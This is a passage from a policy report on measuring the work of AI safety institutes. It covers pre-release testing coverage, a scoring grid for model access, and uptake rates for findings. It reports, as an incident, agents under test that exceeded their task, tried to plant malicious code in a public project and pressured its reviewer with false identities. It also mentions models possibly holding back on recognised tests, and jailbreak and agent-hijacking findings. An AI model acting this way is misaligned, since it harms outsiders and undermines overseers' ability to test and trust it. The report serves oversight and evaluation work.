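CAISI has published several results on Chinese models of this kind, including its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July 2026, AISI posted a joint assessment with CAISI, which found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. The press had reported in June that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its findings. Joint work may therefore give the public some view of American testing that CAISI no longer provides in its own publications.

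Testing an open-weight model after release cannot prevent people from getting a dangerous version, since nobody can recall the copies. Governments can still learn from it how quickly dangerous abilities are spreading. In another study that July, AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another recent open model, GLM-5.2, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare after a closed model first shows a worrying skill.

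One test may not be enough for an open model, because users can modify it. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight biological models whose developers had removed hazardous material from the training data. The filtering was effective, but its effect would not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

An institute could report open-weight models separately. If four of the 12 releases in the earlier example were open-weight models that it had no chance of seeing early, its pre-release coverage of the other eight would be 63% (5 ÷ 8). That is a fairer measure of its performance than the 42% for all 12 releases, but only the lower figure reflects how many new models reached the public without a prior test.

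### The incident of July 2026

Testing can also put outsiders at risk. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. Staff identified 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

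In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had been close and had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people and had no system for monitoring the exercise as it ran.

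AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October it had resumed most of its testing.

Claude models also breached live systems during evaluations. Anthropic then stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for about a month, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). These pauses and the White House's request in September disrupted the testing of new American models for much of the late summer and early autumn, but AISI's running total would not show the disruption.

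Safer tests may also be less informative. National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* points out that testers who cut off an agent's internet connection or restrict its tools may miss abilities they need to know about before release. Some results from before and after AISI's changes may therefore not be fully comparable, even where the token limits are the same.

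### Whether to publish a safety record

An institute that runs dangerous tests should probably publish a safety record beside its count of models tested. The record could include the number of runs in which an agent exceeded its task, how long staff took to notice and then to stop it, and whether anyone outside the institute was harmed. AISI's report already contains most of this for the July incident. The behaviour started on 25 July, and staff discovered it on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. The three-day delay is more worrying than the time taken to contain the problem, since an agent could do a great deal of damage in three days.

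Incident rates would need careful interpretation. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, comes from one exercise with unusually permissive conditions, and 43 of the runs used the model responsible for most of the incidents. AISI is also searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour, so the number of known incidents could rise simply because staff are looking harder.

As with the uptake rate, publishing these figures without a target would be safer, because a target would give managers a reason to stop looking or run shallower tests. AISI said it intended for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the July incident.

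## Measuring the terms of access to models

An institute can only find faults in what it can examine, so the terms on which companies share their models limit what it can report to them or to ministers. A count of models tested does not measure these terms.

A few more days of access before release can matter a great deal. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each day of finding a dangerous fault, and the company needs a week to repair it. If they receive the model 14 days before release, only the first seven days of testing leave time for a repair, and the chance of finding the fault in that time is about 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). The chance rises to 89% with 28 days of access and falls to zero with seven. In all three cases, the institute could truthfully say that it had tested the model before release.

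Access to models is an input, like money and staff, but companies supply it. A low score may reflect weak negotiating by the institute, a company's reluctance or, as in September 2026, the wishes of another country's government. The indicator is therefore more useful for explaining why an institute found little than for judging its managers.

### The parts of access

The easiest terms to record are when an institute gets access to a model and how long that access lasts. The two differ because an institute that gets a model early may lose access at release, before it can check whether a fix worked.

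The state of the model's safeguards also matters, for the reasons given in the previous section. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI's July test of Mythos 5 ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

Testers also learn more if they can see how a model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but a developer may show outsiders only a summary, or nothing. A tester who can read the full reasoning has a better chance of telling whether a model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because it recognised the test and held back. Access to the model's internals, the numerical activity inside it, offers another way to check.

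Information about a model's training helps testers interpret its scores. If the training data included the test questions, a high score in biology may only reflect memorized answers.

The last two parts concern the institute's position more than the model. They are whether the institute can publish its findings and whether its access rests on law, an enforceable contract or goodwill. A memorandum of understanding usually counts as goodwill, because it normally records the parties' intentions without letting either enforce them in court.

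A simple grid could give each part up to two points. The cut-offs below are arbitrary, and another scorer could reasonably choose different ones.

| Part of access | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | After release only | Before release for some frontier models | Before release for all of them |
| Duration | Under a week | One to four weeks | Over four weeks, continuing after release |
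| Safeguards | Public version only | Reduced safeguards for some tests | Reduced safeguards whenever the institute asks |
| Reasoning and internals | Answers only | Full written reasoning | Reasoning and internal activity |
| Training | Public documents only | Answers to some questions | A full account on request |
| Publication | The company has a veto | The company can redact or delay | The institute decides |
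| Basis | Goodwill | Enforceable contract | Legal duty |

### From Bletchley to the agreements of May 2026

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test new models before release. In 2024, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some of them. Computer Weekly reported that the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised these reports as a concern in its final findings before that year's election. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*.

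That proposal would have produced a crude access indicator, a list of which companies had kept their promise and which had not. Someone would also have had to define what the promise covered. Without a list of models and a minimum number of days, a company could have claimed to comply by handing over one model the night before its release.

In August 2024, the American institute announced written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST described them at the time as memoranda of understanding that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed within four months.

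In May 2026, the institute, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk linked these to the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda.

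The number of companies with agreements therefore rose from two to five, while the terms of the first two agreements changed. It is unclear whether CAISI's access to Anthropic and OpenAI improved or worsened. NIST disclosed that the agreements support testing in classified settings and that experts from other parts of government may take part. Those terms are valuable if, for example, a test draws on secret knowledge about weapons. But the announcement did not specify a minimum lead time or who decides what CAISI may publish about a company's model.

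### The interruption of autumn 2026

The US government had already begun to control who could use new American models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that let federal officials vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. The department acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's account in AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

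OpenAI then limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration, at the administration's request, but said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic ended on 30 June, although only selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 at first. By late July, AISI was testing both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

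On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

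OpenAI was still cooperating. AISI tested the company's Astra model in the week of its release (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

On 24 September, two days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

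The stated purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested Astra three weeks earlier, which is hard to reconcile with that policy unless American testers had already finished testing it.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and said AISI would regain access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. The Straits Times carried a more limited version, in which developers could share models with AISI without running afoul of the administration. This would allow companies to share models but not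 oblige them to.

The usual figure for the interruption's length, 17 days, comes from Cavanaugh and Camilleri and matches the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September gives 40 days, and even that is too short for Anthropic, because pre-release testing would have had to start earlier. The interruption may have been much shorter for OpenAI. AISI could settle this by publishing the dates on which it gained and lost access to each model.

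### Agreements signed and access delivered

In July 2026, the department that then oversaw AISI listed AISI's access agreements with the major developers as an achievement. A minister who asked for the number of agreements on 30 September could have received the same answer as in July, even though AISI lacked access to the newest models, because the number would have changed only if a company had formally withdrawn.

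A better measure would compare the access companies promised with the access they delivered. The two companies released at least five models in September: Mythos 5.1, Astra, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. If both complied with the White House's request, AISI had access to at most one of them, Astra, before its release. That is a delivery rate of 20% or less while all the agreements were still nominally in force.

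The episode also showed that a third party could have stopped the test even if Anthropic and AISI both wanted it to go ahead, a weakness that reading the agreements might not have revealed. An access indicator should therefore record who else can interrupt access. For AISI this includes the US government, because most of the leading developers outside China are American. CAISI does not face the same risk from abroad, though its own government can change what it tests and publishes.

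### Access under the law

The EU's AI Office has powers that CAISI and AISI lack. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. It can request access to a model through a programming interface, or to the model's source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission's power to impose these fines began in August 2026.

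On the grid, the AI Office would score two points for the basis of its access, but it might not score well on timing. The Act lets the office evaluate a model when a company's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or when officials need to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It does not give the office a fixed number of days with every new model before release. A voluntary tester on good terms with a company may get the model earlier, and the company's engineers may answer questions that the law does not require them to answer.

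The advantage of legal powers is that a company cannot withdraw its cooperation simply because its priorities have changed. British governments have considered such powers without adopting them. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from the Society for Computers and Law, describes one government's promise to put AISI on a statutory footing. However, the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, which need not involve any power to demand a model.

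In July 2025, a parliamentary question asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers. In reply, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) stressed in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The tone had changed by 12 October 2026, the day after news of the American reversal. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary", though he also said that the government would not rely on law alone.

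It is uncertain how much a British law would have helped in September. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would give an American company a reason to resist an informal request from the White House, because it would lose British customers if it complied.

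It would be less effective against a formal ban like the one in June. An American company given conflicting orders would probably obey its own government and keep the model off the British market. AISI would then have protected British users from an untested product, but it would have learned nothing more about what the model could do, and foreign attackers might still obtain the model.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

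In the weeks after the interruption, two companies gave private evaluators access on terms that look better in some respects than those the governments have disclosed. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, the non-profit that AISI wants to review its July incident, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

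OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fits their day-to-day position better than their authority, because Anthropic invited METR in, while a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

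These arrangements make it easier to judge government access. If a company lets a non-profit see internal information and publish without a veto, it is harder for the company to argue that the same terms are impractical for a government institute. The arrangements also change what would happen without AISI, since METR might find the same faults. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already see growing competition for AISI from American non-profits and other public bodies. Government institutes still have an advantage when a test needs classified knowledge, or when a finding must reach ministers quickly and with some authority.

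### Two arrangements on the grid

The grid can be tried on CAISI's agreements of May 2026 and on AISI's arrangement with Anthropic up to October 2026. The scores are based on official announcements, press reports and what the companies did in practice. "Unknown" means this evidence is not enough to assign a score.

| Part of access | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | AISI with Anthropic |
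| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | At least 1: the agreements allow tests before release | 1: AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 in time |
| Duration | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safeguards | 1: developers "frequently" reduce or remove them | At least 1: cyber safeguards off for Mythos 5 |
| Reasoning and internals | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training | Unknown | Unknown |
| Publication | Unknown | At least 1: AISI published the July incident |
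| Basis | 0: voluntary | 0: voluntary |
| Possible total out of 14 | 2 to 11 | 3 to 11 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so the grid cannot show which institute has the better terms. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, but its cell for publication is unknown because the government ordered it to stop, which is not evidence of what the companies would allow.

A company might reasonably object to publishing how testers can see its model's internals, but the number of days of access and whether there is a veto over publication would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker. Disclosing those two facts would fill the duration cells and most of the gaps on publication.

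Adding up the scores is also questionable, because a high score on one part cannot always make up for a low score on another. An institute that receives full information about a model's training on the day of release still cannot get a fault repaired before then. Publishing each row separately, with a date, would be more useful than publishing a total. AISI's timing score would then have fallen from 2 to 1 in September, if Kelly is right that Anthropic had not left the institute out before.

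### The risk of rewarding deference

If ministers reward an institute for good access, the companies that grant that access gain some influence over the institute's reputation. Testers might soften a report or avoid an expensive problem to secure access to the next model. This is a more specific form of the worry about closeness to industry that Araujo and colleagues recorded in 2024. It is especially relevant to AISI, whose job Narayan (2026) describes in *Artificial Intelligence* as working "in close collaboration" with companies to assess safeguards and suggest mitigations.

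The events of 2026 provide some ambiguous evidence. In August, AISI published its account of the July incident, which reflected worst on Anthropic's model. This suggests that AISI is not afraid of giving offence, but the incident also reflected badly on AISI's own controls, and concealing it would have been risky.

A month later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The American restrictions are a more likely explanation than retaliation, despite the timing, since Anthropic launched the model only for American organisations and the White House later made a similar request of OpenAI. The British government responded mildly. The Cabinet Office said AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic". Officials may have been protecting the relationship, or they may have thought a public row would make it harder to change minds in Washington.

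One reply to the objection is to award points for terms that make an institute independent. On the grid, an institute that accepted a company's veto over publication in return for an extra week of testing would lose points in the publication category. Outsiders can only score the terms if they can see them, and at present they mostly cannot. An auditor with access to the agreements could do the scoring instead, which would also prevent the institute from inflating its own score.

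The 2024 committee's proposal to name companies that do not submit their models would shift some of the pressure back to those companies. It would work best against a company that was delaying by choice, and less well against one that could blame the White House. A legal duty to provide access would do more, because testers would have less reason to fear losing access to the next model. But they would still depend on the company's engineers for help that a statute cannot easily specify.

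Ministers could also consider the access scores alongside the institute's findings. If access improves for several years while reports of serious faults become rarer, the models may have become safer, or the testers may have become more reluctant to criticise the companies. An auditor could look into this by comparing the testers' working notes with the reports sent to the companies.

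## Tracking whether findings are acted on

An institute with good access can find many faults and still achieve little if companies ignore its reports. The uptake rate, the share of findings that recipients acted on, would measure this, but neither AISI nor CAISI publishes one. Most of the available evidence comes from companies describing their own fixes.

### The stages of a finding

| Stage | What happens | Evidence an auditor could request |
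| --- | --- | --- |
| Found | A tester makes the fault occur reliably | Test log |
| Reported | The institute describes it to the company | Dated report |
| Acknowledged | The company reproduces the fault or explains why it disagrees | Written reply |
| Fixed | The company changes the model, its safeguards or the product | Description of the change |
| Retested | The institute attacks the changed version | Second test log |
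| Traced to a decision | The finding alters a choice, such as a release date | Minutes or a public statement |

Knowing the stage at which findings stall can help identify the cause. If companies rarely reply, the reports may be too vague to use. If many repairs fail the retest, companies may be blocking individual prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Retests should include variations on the original attack to detect such repairs.

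A finding can also lead to a decision without a repair. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that AISI and Irregular, a private security firm, had reported its models going beyond the limits of their tests. The company said it would review its procedures for outside testing, according to CyberScoop. AISI and Irregular can both claim to have contributed to that decision.

### Measuring uptake and additionality

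Suppose an institute reports 40 findings to a company in a year, and the company says it has fixed 20 of them. Retests confirm 12 of the fixes, and five of those 12 findings were new to the company.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uptake rate | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| Confirmed uptake rate | 12 ÷ 40 | 30% |
| Confirmed fixes of faults new to the company | 5 ÷ 40 | 12.5% |

All three percentages are accurate, so the institute could quote 50% while a sceptical treasury official quotes 12.5%. The eight unconfirmed fixes also need explaining. If they all failed a retest, 40% of the company's fixes did not work. If nobody had time to retest them, the institute may need more staff.

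The last row attempts to measure additionality, which here means whether the company would have found the fault itself. Whether a fault was new is only a rough guide to this, because the company's staff might soon have found a new fault anyway. A company may also know about a fault and leave it alone because the repair is expensive, then fix it once a government has complained. In that case, the repair depended on the institute even though the fault wasn't new.

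It is more reliable to have the company give an auditor a dated list of known faults before it sees the institute's report than to ask it afterwards what it already knew, because it may not want to admit that it missed something.

Comparing the two lists would also give a rough estimate of how many faults both sides missed. If the company had listed 30 faults and 20 of them matched the institute's 40, the estimated total would be 60 (30 × 40 ÷ 20). Together they would have found 50, so both would have missed about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many are caught both times. The method assumes that the two searches are independent and that every fault is equally easy to find. Both teams would probably find the easy faults, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

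Time to fix is the number of days between the report of a fault and a working repair. An average over repaired faults leaves out those that remain open, which may be the most worrying. Measuring the share of reported faults fixed within 30 days, or before the model's release, avoids this problem.

### What companies have disclosed

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users. CAISI initially thought attackers could not exploit the flaws. Its testers then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on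 other websites. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This account is unusually good evidence of uptake because it includes the number of flaws, the number fixed and the time taken. OpenAI also called the flaws "novel", which suggests some additionality. But the account does not mention a retest, and although both flaws were fixed, two is a small sample, and the company chose to publicise it. CAISI also seems to have found the flaws after the product's release, so a count of flaws fixed before release would omit one of CAISI's clearest successes.

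OpenAI's account of its work with AISI is longer but less precise about the results. From May 2025, AISI attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The teams met roughly once a week. AISI would attack a version, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would retest them.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which OpenAI triaged. Some led to product changes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that screen for harmful content. OpenAI does not say how many problems it fixed or whether any reports led to no action.

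According to OpenAI, AISI considers that the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, anyone developing an attack that evaded all of them would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account. AISI worked with bans switched off and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, so real attackers would have found some of the same faults much harder to discover. That is a reason to treat those faults as less severe. OpenAI's other testing of its biological safeguards, more than 5,000 hours in three campaigns, might also have uncovered some of the faults AISI found.

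Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company acted on the institutes' findings but gives no totals. Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses and used other findings to improve detection. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because blocking that single attack would have left similar ones open. A simple count of fixes would give this restructuring the same weight as a minor patch.

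Anthropic also says that its bug bounties, which invite the public to report faults, produce many varied reports, while specialist teams like the institutes' can find complex faults that require deep technical knowledge. If Anthropic is right, additionality is probably highest for the faults that took the institutes the most skill to find.

| Account | Reported | Fixed | Retested | New to the company |
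| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI on CAISI | Two flaws | Both, within one business day | Not stated | Yes, "novel" |
| OpenAI on AISI | More than a dozen reports | Some, no number | Repeated rounds of testing | Not stated |
| Anthropic on both institutes | No number | Some, no number | Institutes tested later versions | Not stated |

System cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and safety, would be a natural place to publish the missing numbers. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra cites internal and external testing and repair as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work, but it runs this retest itself and does not separate the institutes' findings from others'. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments names both institutes as outside evaluators but does not describe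 what the company changed because of them.

### What governments have disclosed

Official statements add little to the companies' accounts. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* did the same. Neither statement therefore independently confirms that the repairs worked, although both institutes were in a position to do so.

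In a written answer to Parliament on 27 March 2026, Narayan said AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic had addressed before release. This is a claim about an outcome, and ministers are expected to give Parliament accurate information. But he didn't give the number reported or the number addressed, both of which are needed to calculate an uptake rate. "Addressed" could also include vulnerabilities that a company had decided only to monitor.

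AISI's review of 2025 gives numbers only for faults found. Beaumont wrote that work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that a joint exercise on AI agents had identified 62,000. The two figures are almost certainly in different units. Many of the 62,000 may be different attacks on the same weakness, and adding them to the dozens would make the uptake rate meaningless. An institute should define a single finding before it starts counting.

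DSIT's 2025–26 report, published less than four months after Narayan's answer, describes AISI's year without giving the number of faults found or fixed. Secrecy is a weak excuse for this omission, because attackers would learn nothing useful from being told, for example, that AISI had reported 40 faults and confirmed 12 repairs.

### The 40-fold rise in expert effort

Instead of following individual faults, an institute can measure how hard a model's safeguards are to defeat. In the comparison behind the 40-fold figure, AISI's experts took ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known technique. The second model, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new technique. Both attacks were about equally effective once they worked.

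This figure tracks an outcome, because the companies' safeguards changed, and an institute can't improve it by filing many easy reports. But it does not show who caused the change. AISI links the progress to several companies adding layers of protection, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and working harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. AISI's reports may have helped with the work on jailbreaks, but the companies might have made most of the same improvements without them.

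Greater model capability alone seems unlikely to explain why safeguards improved. If it did, neither AISI nor the companies' safety teams would deserve much credit. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, AISI found almost no relationship between how capable models were and how well they resisted attack, with differences in capability accounting for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

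Progress was much slower outside biological misuse and on some companies' models. This difference could reflect AISI's influence, since its published work with OpenAI concentrated on biology, or the companies' own efforts, since they were also working heavily on biology. The comparison cannot separate the two causes.

The figure also compares only two models, which AISI did not name. If different companies made them, some of the gap may reflect one company's greater care rather than six months of progress. The ten-minute result depended on a working attack that someone had already published. A more reliable measure would track each company's models separately and have equally skilled testers make several attempts on each model.

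### The cyber-range report of December 2026

Some findings do not call for a repair. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models broke in during every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

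AISI said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI gives a model that rating if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol lower, as "High".

An uptake rate is a poor measure for findings that confirm what a company has already concluded. If uptake requires the company to change something, AISI's report counts as a failure, because OpenAI had already reached the same conclusion. But if agreement is enough, an institute could score 100% by telling companies what they already believe. It would be better to count confirmations separately.

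Confirmation is still valuable because companies have reasons to misjudge their own models. A low rating may allow a company to release a model with fewer precautions, while a high one can attract publicity. AISI's test could also have contradicted OpenAI, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show.

However, the evidence for the rating is not conclusive. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The models also succeeded on only one simulated network, which is well short of succeeding against many real ones.

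The finding may have had more effect outside OpenAI. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. If AISI counted only changes by developers, it would miss any improvements that advice led to.

### Agencies that publish their uptake

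Some other agencies that cannot enforce their recommendations have tracked uptake for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes to regulators, manufacturers and operators. The Transportation Department must by law reply to a recommendation within 90 days, but it can refuse to comply. If AI companies had a similar duty, every finding would at least get a reply.

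NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, closed 67 with an acceptable response and closed nine with an unacceptable one. Of those 76 closures, 88% were acceptable.

Dividing the 67 acceptable closures by the 131 new recommendations would give a misleading uptake rate of 51%. Closing a recommendation usually takes several years, so most of the 67 closures are probably for recommendations made in earlier years. The board also counts a new recommendation once, however many organisations receive it, but counts closures separately for each recipient. An AI safety institute that reported the same fault to three companies would similarly have to decide whether to count one finding or three.

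In NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year*, the acceptance rate stays between 80.5% and 82.5% from 1988 to 2008. A series this steady is probably cumulative, in which case one year of low acceptance would barely change it.

Average uptake rates also hide large differences between recipients. The Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations, according to a journalism centre's analysis reported in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). An AI safety institute should therefore publish its uptake rate for each company, because a cooperative developer could raise the average enough to hide one that fixes almost nothing.

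The NTSB decides whether a response to its recommendations is good enough. In April 2026 it closed three recommendations prompted by a 2022 seaplane crash that killed ten people. Among other changes, the manufacturer had rewritten its maintenance manual to require a new lock ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part it secures. Closing the recommendations confirmed that the manual had changed, but not that mechanics were following it. An AI safety institute can do better by attacking the repaired model to test whether the fix works.

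The board also records changes that organisations make during an investigation. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 356 such "safety actions". For example, after a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at a Pennsylvania station, the transit authority worked with investigators and cut approach speeds at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 mph. AI companies may also fix faults informally after a call with the testers, and an institute that counted only formal reports would miss those fixes.

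The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can put public pressure on those who delay. In January 2026 it issued 50 recommendations about the 2025 collision over Washington that killed 67 people. Six months later, its chair insisted that all 50 were necessary (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). An AI safety institute could not safely describe an open fault in the same way, but it could publish the number each company had left unrepaired.

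The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, allows for slow responses by waiting four years before it reports the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented. In most years since the mid-2010s, that share has been about three-quarters. Four years would be far too long for AI models, which companies often replace within months, but an institute could still wait the same amount of time before counting each finding, perhaps 30 or 90 days.

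### Easy findings and severity weights

InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of National Transportation Safety Board recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. The board had closed nearly a quarter of them as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash. Cost was one reason for long delays. The board could probably have raised its acceptance rate by asking for cheaper changes, but that would not have made passengers safer.

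Severity weighting gives serious faults more influence on the rate. Suppose the 40 findings in the earlier example break down as follows, with weights chosen for illustration:

| Severity | Weight | Reported | Fixed | Points fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 10 | 4 | 1 | 10 of 40 |
| Moderate | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 of 36 |
| Minor | 1 | 24 | 16 | 16 of 24 |
| Total | | 40 | 20 | 35 of 100 |

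The unweighted uptake rate is 50%, but the weighted rate is 35%, because the company fixed mostly minor faults. If it had fixed all four severe faults, ten moderate ones and six minor ones, the unweighted rate would still be 50%, but the weighted rate would be 76%.

Weighting also makes padding less effective. If the testers reported 20 more minor faults and the company fixed them all, the ordinary rate would rise by 17 percentage points, to 67%, and the weighted rate by 11 points, to 46%.

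Weighting the repair rate by severity does not stop testers from leaving out faults that they expect the company to ignore, and it can make this more tempting. For example, omitting three unrepaired severe faults could raise the unweighted rate only from 50% to 54%, but the weighted rate from 35% to 50%.

Testers could also upgrade a fault to "severe" once they knew the company had fixed it. To prevent this, the institute should record the severity when it reports the fault to the company. Publishing a separate count for severe faults, such as "four reported, one fixed", would let readers see the most important result without relying on anyone's choice of weights.

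## Measuring the use of research and evaluation tools

An institute can also change how others test AI models by giving away software and publishing research. Other people's use of that software or research is an outcome, and outsiders can check much of the evidence for it, which they cannot do with an institute's private reports to companies.

### What Inspect does

In May 2024, AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced the release of Inspect as open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and change. The software's documentation, AISI's *Inspect*, divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset holds the tasks, with correct answers or guidance for marking. A solver controls how the model works on each task. It might only pass the question to the model, ask the model to criticise its first answer, or let the model act as an agent with tools. A scorer then marks the result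 by comparing text or by having another model grade it.

Inspect lets a tester run the same evaluation on models from different companies by changing the model's name in a command. It logs each run and can isolate the code that models write. A companion library, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

### Why downloads exaggerate use

In 2026, Pepy's *inspect-ai* page showed 115.5 million total downloads of the software, including 3.7 million in the latest 30 days. Far fewer people than that test AI models, but cloud systems often set up a fresh machine for each job and download the software again. If 50 teams' systems each did this 2,000 times a day, they would generate 3 million downloads a month.

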